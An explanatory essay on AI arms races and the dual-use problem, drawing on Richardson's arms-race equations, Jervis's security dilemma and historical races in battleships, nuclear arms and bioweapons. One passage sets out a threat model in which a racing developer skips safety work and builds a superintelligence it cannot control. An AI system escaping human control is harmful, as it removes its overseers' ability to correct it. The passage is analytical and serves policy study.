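# Arms races in AI and the dual-use problem: why security research, disclosure and controls rarely settle the competition

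## What an arms race is, and whether AI is in one

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its military capability largely in response to the other's build-up. The textbook cases are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives and journalists have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), some to call for more spending and others for restraint. Whether the label fits matters because people who accept it tend to propose Cold War remedies such as treaties and inspections.

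Political scientists define an arms race fairly strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. It requires the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic causes. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put the normal growth of defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but they commonly look for a build-up well above the usual pace. By this standard, a state that buys new weapons with a rival in mind, but at the usual pace, is only modernising.

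Commercial rivals also respond to each other's products, but their customers usually gain, because a better phone is useful to its buyer whatever the competitor sells. A warship loses much of its value once the rival state launches a similar one, so two states can spend heavily on their fleets for years and end up much poorer and no safer.

Unlike a sprint, an arms race usually has no finish line, and a lead lasts only until the other side catches up. Some people believe that AI does have a finish line, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable humans, or the superintelligence far beyond human ability that might follow it. On this view, whoever gets there first may gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Specialists use the word "race" loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*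 (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND, has no shared definition of a race, and its editors mention an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

A security dilemma lies behind most arms races. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Drivers face a similar problem when one who worries about crashes buys a heavy car. The car protects the family inside but makes a collision more dangerous for people in small cars, some of whom then buy heavy cars too. Robert Jervis described this pattern among states in 1978. As Scharre notes, the political scientist Charles Glaser later asked why it should count as a problem, since a state may be happy to see its rival less secure. It is a problem because the rival's response can cancel the gain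 or leave both sides worse off. A security dilemma doesn't require abnormal spending, so the concept covers many more cases than Wallace's definition does.

Dual-use knowledge or technology serves both civilian and military purposes, or can be used both to protect and to harm. Lock picks, for example, can help a locksmith let in a tenant who has lost her keys or help a burglar break in. The overlap is unusually large in AI. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies use but nobody would call weapons. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe go further and argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an outsider inspecting a system cannot easily tell which it is.

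### Three competitions under one word

When people talk about the AI race they may have any of three contests in mind, and the prizes differ.

States compete for military strength and for the economic growth that pays for it. The main rivals are the United States and China. Scharre expects the civilian gains from AI to matter more than the military ones over the long run, citing the industrial revolution as evidence. Between 1830 and 1890 output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by 7 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, finds that China is now behind the United States in advanced chips and in the performance of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far).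 China is ahead in electricity generation and the speed of data-centre construction, and it has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium.

Companies compete for customers, capital and compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. They also compete for elite engineers and data scientists, who by Ferguson's estimate number only in the hundreds. He puts the number of serious contenders at around five, with a range from "perhaps just two" to a dozen at most.

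Attackers and defenders of software compete mainly for time. Both look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use, and the attacker tries to exploit a flaw before the defender can find it and distribute a fix. Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who explains that the two jobs are unequal because the attacker needs only one usable flaw in the target, while the defender has to keep finding and patching every flaw in every system.

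A single product can affect all three contests at once. In 2026 the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model whose findings included a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access so they could repair their software. Ferguson sees this step as a threat to Anthropic's commercial rivals and as alarming news for Beijing, which had no equivalent.

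### Counting the money

Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions for an arms race, but he rejects the label because military spending on AI was too low. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. The estimate may be crude, since Scharre says AI is much harder to count than ships or missiles, but no plausible correction would have shown a spending spiral like the Anglo-German one.

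The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists a request of $58.5 billion for AI and a programme to link the services' command systems. That is nearly twelve times the 2020 estimate and about 4 per cent of the total request of some $1.45 trillion. The comparison with 2020 overstates the growth, because the new figure includes command networks that the earlier count may have left out, and because $46 billion of it is a multi-year sum. That $46 billion is for what the administration calls a sovereign AI arsenal, meaning government-owned data centres and supercomputers. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, gives $29.5 billion for this initiative in 2027, presumably the first part of the larger sum. Edwards (2026), in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*,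 reports a further $74 billion or more for drones, many of which rely on AI, and defences against them, triple the 2026 level.

The defence budget as a whole would also pass Wallace's test. Wallace's upper figure was 25 per cent, and a Pentagon official told reporters in April 2026 that the budget request was a 42 per cent increase, according to the defence publisher Janes.

But the $46 billion for AI and most of the drone money are only requested. They sit in a separate $350 billion package, which Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations* describes senators moving part of the package into the ordinary budget, including $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. House appropriators called the whole plan "risky and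 uncoordinated". Their own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, has $1 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, for which the administration wanted nearly $55 billion. Lackey (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, published in July 2026, that leading Republican appropriators had expressed doubts about the package. He acknowledges an interest in larger budgets, because his firm sells AI planning software to the armed forces. He also found no dedicated money for AI software in the White House's emergency request of June 2026, although the president had ordered faster adoption of AI across the national security agencies that same month.

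Without the package, the figures are much closer to Scharre's account. AI and joint command total $12.5 billion, a little over 1 per cent of a regular budget of about $1.1 trillion, and total growth drops from 42 per cent to single figures before inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its sum the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history in real terms, but notes that it is 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

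Two of Wallace's other conditions are also in doubt. He requires rapid growth on both sides at once, but these budget papers don't cover what China's armed forces spend on AI. He also requires that the rivalry drive the growth, but some of the American increase comes from the 2026 war with Iran, which depleted munitions stores and operating accounts. Lackey cites an outside estimate that the war added $34 billion to $42 billion in costs.

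One of Scharre's reasons for avoiding the word "arms" is weaker now, because armed forces can use what commercial AI investment builds. He noted in passing that private companies do most of the investing in AI, and that most of this money does not go into weapons. Ferguson uses a figure of $4 trillion to $9 trillion for capital spending by four American technology companies over five years. Even the low end is $800 billion a year, almost fourteen times the whole military AI request. According to a *Financial Times* report that Ferguson quotes, American forces in the Iran war used a Palantir targeting system alongside Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. With a dual-use technology, a defence budget covers only part of a state's military capability, perhaps the smaller part, so Wallace's measure suits AI much less well than it suits battleships.

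Scharre still sees reasons to worry. He thinks "security dilemma" is the better name, and he describes two ways in which states could harm themselves without any surge in spending. In one, each side automates more of its operations to react as fast as the other, until battles move too quickly for commanders to control. In the other, armed forces rush new systems into service before testing them properly. His example of rushed testing is the American V-22 aircraft, which has nothing to do with AI. Under schedule pressure, its makers and the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

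### Two cases for taking the race seriously

Ferguson, writing in June 2026, sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between the superpowers. He lists nine constraints on these races, including chips, electricity, skilled labour and investors' patience, and notes that regulation is not one of them in the United States. The federal centre that evaluates AI models has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than a top laboratory pays a senior researcher.

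Ferguson argues that the United States has better chips and models than China and will probably reach AGI first. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, so for at least six months Washington would have a cyber weapon that Beijing lacked. Ferguson compares this to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and doubts that Xi Jinping can count on the restraint that Harry Truman's government showed. Fear might lead someone in Xi's position to move first, most plausibly by asserting control over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson therefore wants arms control now, while China is behind and has a reason to talk.

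Much of this is conjecture about one man's thinking. The Chinese evidence that Ferguson cites is an article by the head of state security about guarding against risks from frontier technologies, and a government could publish such an article without considering striking first. Ferguson also doesn't try to show that each state's military budget is driving up the other's. He describes one side's lead making the other feel unsafe, which is a security dilemma in Jervis's sense. On that point, he and Scharre are closer than their different terms suggest.

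*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race to build superintelligence, which would have a finish line. The first is that the United States loses. The second is that the race starts a war. Two governments could each believe themselves stronger, because states cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, or one could attack for fear of falling permanently behind. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that both rivals have nuclear weapons and that it is hard to imagine either going to war over the other's apparently harmless research. The third danger, which they regard as new, is that everybody loses because the winner builds a superintelligence it cannot control. Making such a system safe takes longer than just building it, so a state or company that fears coming second has a reason to skip the safety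 work.

How much of this holds depends on whether developing AGI first is worth as much as the racers think. James Fearon, in the RAND volume, argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a competent rival's nuclear forces or to block every warhead. Nobody could test such a plan in advance, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys. If he is right, a state that took risks with safety to get there first would gain little. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a disarming strike could still attack.

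Rendall and colleagues make the strongest claims about the dangers of a race, but they also doubt that it has begun yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public at least, China does not talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. American policy is inconsistent, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

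### Whether the word helps to make the race

If China is not yet racing, calling the situation a race could help start one. Rendall and colleagues worry that Beijing may feel compelled to compete if the American story becomes widely accepted. Scharre had already advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because they encourage other states to cut corners on testing. If American leaders announce that they are in a race for dominance, Chinese leaders may believe them and secretly speed up their own programmes, which Americans could then cite as proof that the race was real.

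The evidence that race talk affects domestic policy is better. Ferguson recounts that Donald Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. He postponed it, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and signed a weaker version on 2 June. A political action committee with technology industry backing uses the same argument against AI rules in general.

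The reply is that rivals watch capabilities, whatever language anyone uses. Beijing could learn without a speech that Mythos could break into widely used software, and that the Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days. On this view, milder language from Washington would change little if the chips, models and weapons stayed the same.

That is probably right about things a rival can see. But Ferguson, whose account is the reply's strongest support, includes more than capabilities in his list of what must frighten Beijing. He also lists the stated aim of "global AI dominance", the defence secretary's promise of an "AI-first" force and a Palantir executive's book on mobilisation. He suspects that press reports exaggerated what AI did in Iran but frightened America's adversaries anyway. A naval attaché could count battleships in harbour, but nobody can count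 a model's abilities that way, so officials have to rely on announcements, rumour and leaks. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that a long period of such uncertainty is the most dangerous part of the approach to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might even be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks the danger is speed. Neither has a past case that settles the question, though both would presumably agree that what states believe about each other's AI matters a great deal.

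Dropping the label "arms race" would not remove the underlying difficulty. A model that finds a flaw so that a bank can fix it has also found a flaw that a thief could use, and a data centre that serves office workers can also serve a military targeting staff. Physicists faced the same difficulty in 1939, when they saw that a nuclear chain reaction might yield both electricity and bombs. The first bomb came about six years before the first power station. Scientists, companies and governments have since tried publishing, keeping secrets, restricting sales and signing agreements, yet the tension between useful research and dangerous use keeps returning.

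## How fear drives states to race, with four earlier cases

The security dilemma can draw two governments into an arms race even if neither wants war. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to put this process into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model is very simple, but *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares its influence on the study of arms races with that of supply and demand curves in economics.

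### Richardson's equations

Richardson gave each of two rival states one equation:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast the first state's level changes. The reaction term, ky, is the push from the rival's arms, and a larger k means a stronger response. The cost term, −ax, slows the build-up, since a state with a large force finds it harder to pay for more. The grievance term, g, stands for resentments and ambitions that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. It is negative if the state is content. The second equation describes the other state in the same way.

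Suppose the two states are identical, with a = 1 and g = 1. Arms stop growing when reaction and grievance together equal cost, which happens at a level of g/(a − k). If k is 0.5, both states settle at 2, where each adds 1 in reaction to the rival and 1 out of grievance, and cost takes away 2. If k is 0.9, they settle at 10, so a reaction 1.8 times as strong leads to five times as many arms. If k is above 1, reaction always exceeds cost, and arms grow without limit. If k is 1.1 and both states start with no arms, each has about 17 units after ten units of time, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty.

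When the two states differ, their arms levels settle only if ab is greater than kl, so a calm government can steady a nervous one. If both cost terms are 1, a state with a reaction of 2 facing a state with a reaction of 0.4 will stop at 15 units of arms, while its rival stops at 7. Smith notes, however, that three countries together may be unstable even if every pair of them is stable. For example, two identical states with a reaction of 0.6 settle at 2.5 units each, but if three such states each respond to both of the others, each state's combined reaction is 1.2 and their arms grow without limit.

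In Richardson's equations, two states that scrapped every weapon but kept their grievances would both start rearming at once. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, describes another case, in which both states are content but highly reactive. If k is 1.5 and g is −1, the tipping point is 2. The states will disarm if they start with 1.9 units each but race if they start with 2.1, although neither has any quarrel with the other. An outsider could easily mistake their behaviour for aggression, and Richardson suspected that people often did.

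Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of two alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined spending rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, with yearly increases of £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. When he plotted these increases against total spending, the four points lay almost on a straight line, as the model predicts if reaction is stronger than cost. The line reaches zero at about £195 million, which Richardson took as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances, measured by their trade, would just have offset. On his reading, the four powers were only about £4 million past the tipping point in 1909.

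The fit is striking but rests on only four points. German spending hardly moved between 1909 and 1911, then jumped by 40 per cent in 1913, which doesn't look much like a steady reaction to any other country. Smith adds the deeper problem that spending would accelerate in the same way if each country's generals and arms makers were pushing up its budget regardless of what other countries did, or if both countries were responding to a third. Later researchers who tried to estimate the equations from budget figures found little evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 looked like the best case, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

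### Two games that look alike

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined what happens when they do think, using two games in which each side chooses to hold back or arm.

The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, so all of them would stay if they trusted each other. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament. Each state prefers that to being the only one with weapons, but would rather arm than be the only one without them.

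In the prisoner's dilemma, a state's first choice is to be the only side with weapons. Mutual restraint comes second, both sides arming comes third, and being the only side without weapons comes last. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, so in a single round both arm, even though both prefer mutual restraint. Restraint becomes possible if the states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, with no known end, because a state that cheats today loses the other's cooperation later.

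Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, being the only armed side at 3, both sides arming at 2 and being the only unarmed side at 0. Holding back is the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will hold back too. If being the only unarmed side is less disastrous, worth 1 instead of 0, the chance only has to be more than half. If the state instead values being the only armed side at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and arming is the better choice even when the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

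Jervis thinks the fear of being the only unarmed side does most to drive the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to respond to the first ambiguous sign. He illustrates how fear narrows the options with a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favours a British railway. It never mentions the option of neither side building.

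### When defence looks like attack

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse under two conditions. One is that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. The other is that weapons for attack and weapons for defence look the same, so a state cannot arm itself without appearing to threaten its neighbours. Combining the two gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
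|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous situation: even peaceful states behave like aggressors, and races are likely | States still alarm each other, but all of them can often be reasonably safe |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may succeed; a neighbour's choice of weapons gives warning | The safest situation: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

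Jervis places most of history in the top right. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They were wrong about the technology. Jervis thinks France and Germany could both have been secure behind strong defences, and that if their leaders had understood this, nobody would have had a reason to strike first in the summer of 1914.

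In a nuclear arms race, the type of missile can matter more than the number. A land-based missile can destroy the other side's missiles before they leave the ground, so the other side has reason to respond to each new one. A submarine-launched missile is of little use against the other side's submarines. If both sides relied on submarines, each could ignore how many missiles the other built, and k in Richardson's model would fall close to zero. Jervis admits that this works only if governments believe that being able to retaliate is enough. If they think that having more missiles than the other side brings political influence, they will still respond when the other side builds more.

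### The battleship race

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 started the race with Britain. According to the historian Sondhaus, the first provided for 19 battleships and the second for 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted two large German ships for every three British ones. He chose this ratio because Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of beating 60 German ones, and he believed that it could neither afford nor crew so many (Seligmann, 2016, *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*).

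In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones nearly obsolete. Germany decided that year to build three such ships annually, and in 1908 it raised the rate to four. A speaker in *Navy Estimates, 1908-9* (1908), from Parliament's official record, Hansard, put German naval spending at £14 million for the previous year and expected it to reach £23 million in 1911. The forecast implied growth of about 13 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, enough to pass Wallace's test for an arms race.

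In the naval scare of 1909, reports reached the British government that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable, as Seligmann recounts in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Suppliers were said to be assembling materials in November 1908 for ships not due to be started until the following April. Germany insisted that it would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts in 1912, but the British government feared 17. According to a question in Hansard (1911), the prime minister had justified four extra British ships solely by the possibility that Germany would have 17. The government went ahead with them in July 1909, bringing the British total to 20. In March 1910 the minister for the navy, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that Germany had 13 dreadnoughts built or under construction and had apparently not yet ordered the next four (Hansard, 1910).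 The forecast of 17 now looked doubtful, but Britain was already building its extra ships.

Tirpitz had expected a contest in numbers, but Britain also competed in quality. It made each new class of ship bigger, faster and better armed, so Germany had to build more ships and pay more for each one. McKenna's budget for 1910–11 was £40.6 million (Hansard, 1910), nearly twice what the speaker in 1908 had expected Germany to spend in 1910. Britain raised taxes to pay for its navy, even though this led to a constitutional crisis, while Germany's political system made new taxes much harder to pass. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, concludes that Britain had won almost as soon as the open race began. Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British total,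 short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz wanted.

Talks failed repeatedly, including those held when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (Maurer, 1997) attributes the failure to the two governments' opposed aims, since Britain wanted to remove the German threat and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. Bönker adds that even Britain was interested in limits mainly as a way to stay ahead at lower cost. The great powers did not agree on limits for battleships until the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, after Germany had lost the war and its fleet.

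Germans feared that the Royal Navy would appear without warning and sink their new fleet in harbour, as it had done to the Danes at Copenhagen a century earlier. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls Grey's argument half right. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy could seize German trade and colonies at any time.

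But Tirpitz built the fleet to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world empire, not because he had misread British intentions. Britain wanted to keep command of the sea. Perfect information about each other's plans would have clarified the quarrel but not ended it. The battleship race was therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt. It may fit neither, since it is not obvious that Tirpitz would have preferred mutual restraint to an expensive race.

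Some historians doubt that Britain was reacting to Germany. They think the navy worried mainly about French and Russian cruisers, and used the public's alarm about Germany to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann rejects this, pointing out that Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905 and that British naval intelligence had been studying the German danger since the start of the century. Bönker takes a middle position, arguing that France and Russia drove British policy until after 1906 and that Germany became a primary concern only later. As in Smith's statistical problem, the fact that both navies grew doesn't show which was responding to the other.

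Bönker thinks the naval race did not cause the decisions of July 1914 that led to war, though losing it made Germany's leaders more afraid of decline and readier to take risks.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris to keep its measurements of those neutrons private. Joliot's team published anyway, in March and April. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a new kind of explosive. As in a stag hunt, Szilard's plan could work only if every laboratory cooperated.

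In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists and journal editors set up a voluntary system for holding back papers on uranium. It kept at least one valuable result from Germany, the finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. After getting poor results with less pure graphite, German physicists came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce and made at a single plant in Norway.

The silence also made one Soviet physicist suspicious. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young researcher who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, searched foreign journals in a library for responses to his work and found none. He also noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had sent Moscow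 a secret British report on the bomb the previous autumn.

Fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic programme in its early years. The programme cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its height. Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort, and papers that American investigators found in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that it was nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The war with Japan and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the project new purposes. Some of the work might have continued without them because so many people and factories were already committed to it,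 but it is hard to say how much.

The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb whose design relied heavily on information from its spies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, so this time the United States had been too complacent. Washington then argued about whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviets got ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. The supporters won, and the United States tested its first full hydrogen device in 1952. The Soviet Union matched the design in 1955. Both arsenals later grew to tens of thousands of warheads, and deep cuts came only as the Cold War ended.

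Richardson's equations fit the wartime part of this story badly. The reaction term depends on the rival's arms, but Germany never had an atomic bomb, and the Americans were responding to an estimate. The equations fit better after 1945, when each side was responding to weapons that existed. But the two governments also had a real conflict over the future of Europe and much else, and the model would have to represent all of this with the single constant g.

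### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence estimates soon allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Sondhaus compares the rhetoric of the battleship era with this later alarm. The two are closely alike, and both included disputed forecasts of what the rival would have within a few years.

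The gap actually favored the United States. The first successful American spy satellite returned its photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. The true number of working launch pads was even smaller. The United States already had more missiles that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could reach the United States, as well as far more bombers.

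Several parties had reasons to believe in the missile gap, or to let others believe in it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to gain influence from weapons he did not have. The American air force, which would operate any new missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted the worst forecasts, but he could not explain why in public without revealing the flights.

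The correction did not stop the build-up. Kennedy's government still ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1967 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, conceded that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. The mistaken American fear also helped to cause a Soviet build-up. Khrushchev tried to make up for his weakness by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles quickly and passed the American total by about 1970.

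Learning that a rival has fewer weapons than expected is reassuring, but better information does not calm a race when it shows leaders that their own weapons could be lost in an hour. The bombers and missiles of the 1950s were vulnerable to surprise attack, which gave both sides a reason to strike first. Jervis thinks the period would have been more dangerous if leaders had fully understood this.

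### The Soviet biological programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention came into force in 1975 but had no system of inspections. In the years after signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an organisation that worked on drugs and vaccines in public and on weapons in secret. The hidden programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

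In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but foreign inspectors have never had full access to the military laboratories.

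This case is the hardest for Richardson's model to explain. If the rival has no arms, his equation leaves only grievance and cost, so a large programme should shrink towards the level that grievance alone can support, but the Soviet programme expanded. Fear may still explain some of the expansion. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American programme was continuing in secret. If so, the two sides were in a stag hunt without trust, because the Americans had stopped but could not prove it in a way Moscow would accept.

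Other explanations are at least as plausible. The programme gave money and status to the laboratories and ministries that ran it, and secrecy prevented outsiders from questioning its purpose. Leaders may also have wanted a weapon that no rival had. Deterrence cannot have been the main purpose, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

### What recurs, and where fear is not the explanation

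Overestimating a rival's arms can turn a limited build-up into an endless one, because states respond to the arms they believe the other side has. Richardson's identical states settle at 2 when k is 0.5. If each believes that its rival has twice as many arms as it really has, the effect is the same as doubling k to 1, and the build-up never stops. Officials have reasons to overestimate, since warning of 17 battleships when there are 13 wastes money, but the reverse mistake may lose a war. The CIA's forecast for the Soviet atomic bomb shows that officials don't always overestimate. That forecast was also about how fast a rival could learn something, which may be harder to judge than how much it has built.

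Arms programmes often continue after the fears that started them have faded. Richardson's model doesn't account for this, because its states begin to cut back as soon as reaction and grievance fall below cost. When a threat turns out to be smaller than expected, a real programme's staff, suppliers and political supporters can usually find another reason to continue it, and sometimes the reason is a good one.

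A lead in technology tends to be short. Germany had its first dreadnought in service by 1909, and HMS Dreadnought had also reduced the value of Britain's large lead in older battleships. Britain's lasting advantage was that it was willing and able to outspend Germany, which kept it ahead in numbers until the war and beyond.

Reassurance can end a race that comes from misplaced fear, but it may help the more ambitious side if the race comes from a real conflict of aims. Jervis recognised this danger in his own theory. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War, and their policy helped lead to a war that devastated Europe. A government usually has to decide whether to reassure a rival before it knows which kind of rival it faces. Historians can now establish Tirpitz's purpose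 from secret papers that the British cabinet could not read at the time.

### Why AI is a harder case

In all four cases governments were the only customers, so the orders stopped when a government lost interest. AI earns money from ordinary customers, and this changes two terms in the model. The cost term, a, becomes weaker because a data centre that pays for itself is much less of a burden than a fleet. With k at 0.5 and the grievance constant, g, at 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.6 raises the resting level from 2 to 10, and lowering it below 0.5 removes the resting level. The constant g also becomes larger, since companies would go on building even if the foreign rival disappeared. Both changes push towards more capability even if nobody becomes more afraid.

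They also make fear harder to detect. Smith's warning about rising budgets applies especially to AI, where rapid growth on both sides of the Pacific could come from a security dilemma, commercial demand or both. Trade is no longer a clear sign of goodwill either. Richardson subtracted exports from armaments because he treated trade as cooperation, but a shipment of advanced chips is a friendly sale that may also strengthen the buyer's military.

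AI looks worse than most of the earlier weapons on one of Jervis's two conditions, because offensive and defensive systems are hard to tell apart, and even civilian and military ones are often identical. The other condition, whether attack has the advantage, is uncertain and probably depends on the use. The balance in software security could be quite different from that on a battlefield. Leaders in 1914 misjudged rifles, railways and trenches that they had been able to study for years, so today's leaders could easily misjudge whether AI favours attack.

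Richardson's equations may also fit AI poorly, because they assume that each extra unit of arms brings no more benefit than the one before. Smith reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that some new military technologies bring increasing returns, so a state that is already ahead gains more from each further step. The leader may then pull away, which gives the weaker side a reason to switch to another weapon instead of trying to match it. AI could bring increasing returns if AI research speeds up further AI research. The short technological leads of the nuclear age would then be a poor guide to AI, though rivals who can copy or steal the results might still catch up.

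AI would also be harder for a government to stop. Nixon could close the American biological weapons programme because the government owned it. If a president cancelled every military AI contract, the most capable models, and most of the people who know how to build them, would remain in private companies that would still be competing with each other.

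## Races between AI companies and what they do to safety

Most of the people who can build a frontier model work for competing companies, so the care they take depends partly on what the competition rewards. According to a common argument, it rewards cutting corners on safety. Safety work uses time and compute that a company could spend on making its models more capable. The first company to reach a new capability may gain customers and investors that latecomers never win over. If something goes badly wrong, much of the harm falls on outsiders or on all the companies alike. And a company that slows down cannot count on its rivals to do the same. If all this is true, each company will take less care than it would if it had no rivals, and less than they would all choose if they could decide together.

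Any of these premises could be wrong. Safety work can pay for itself, since a bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' data. Being first may matter little if customers switch easily. A company may fear a disaster enough to avoid it out of self-interest, and its rivals may show restraint if it does. Economists and philosophers have modeled these races to see which of these factors matter most, and their models can now be checked against events in 2026, when several companies slowed down for a while.

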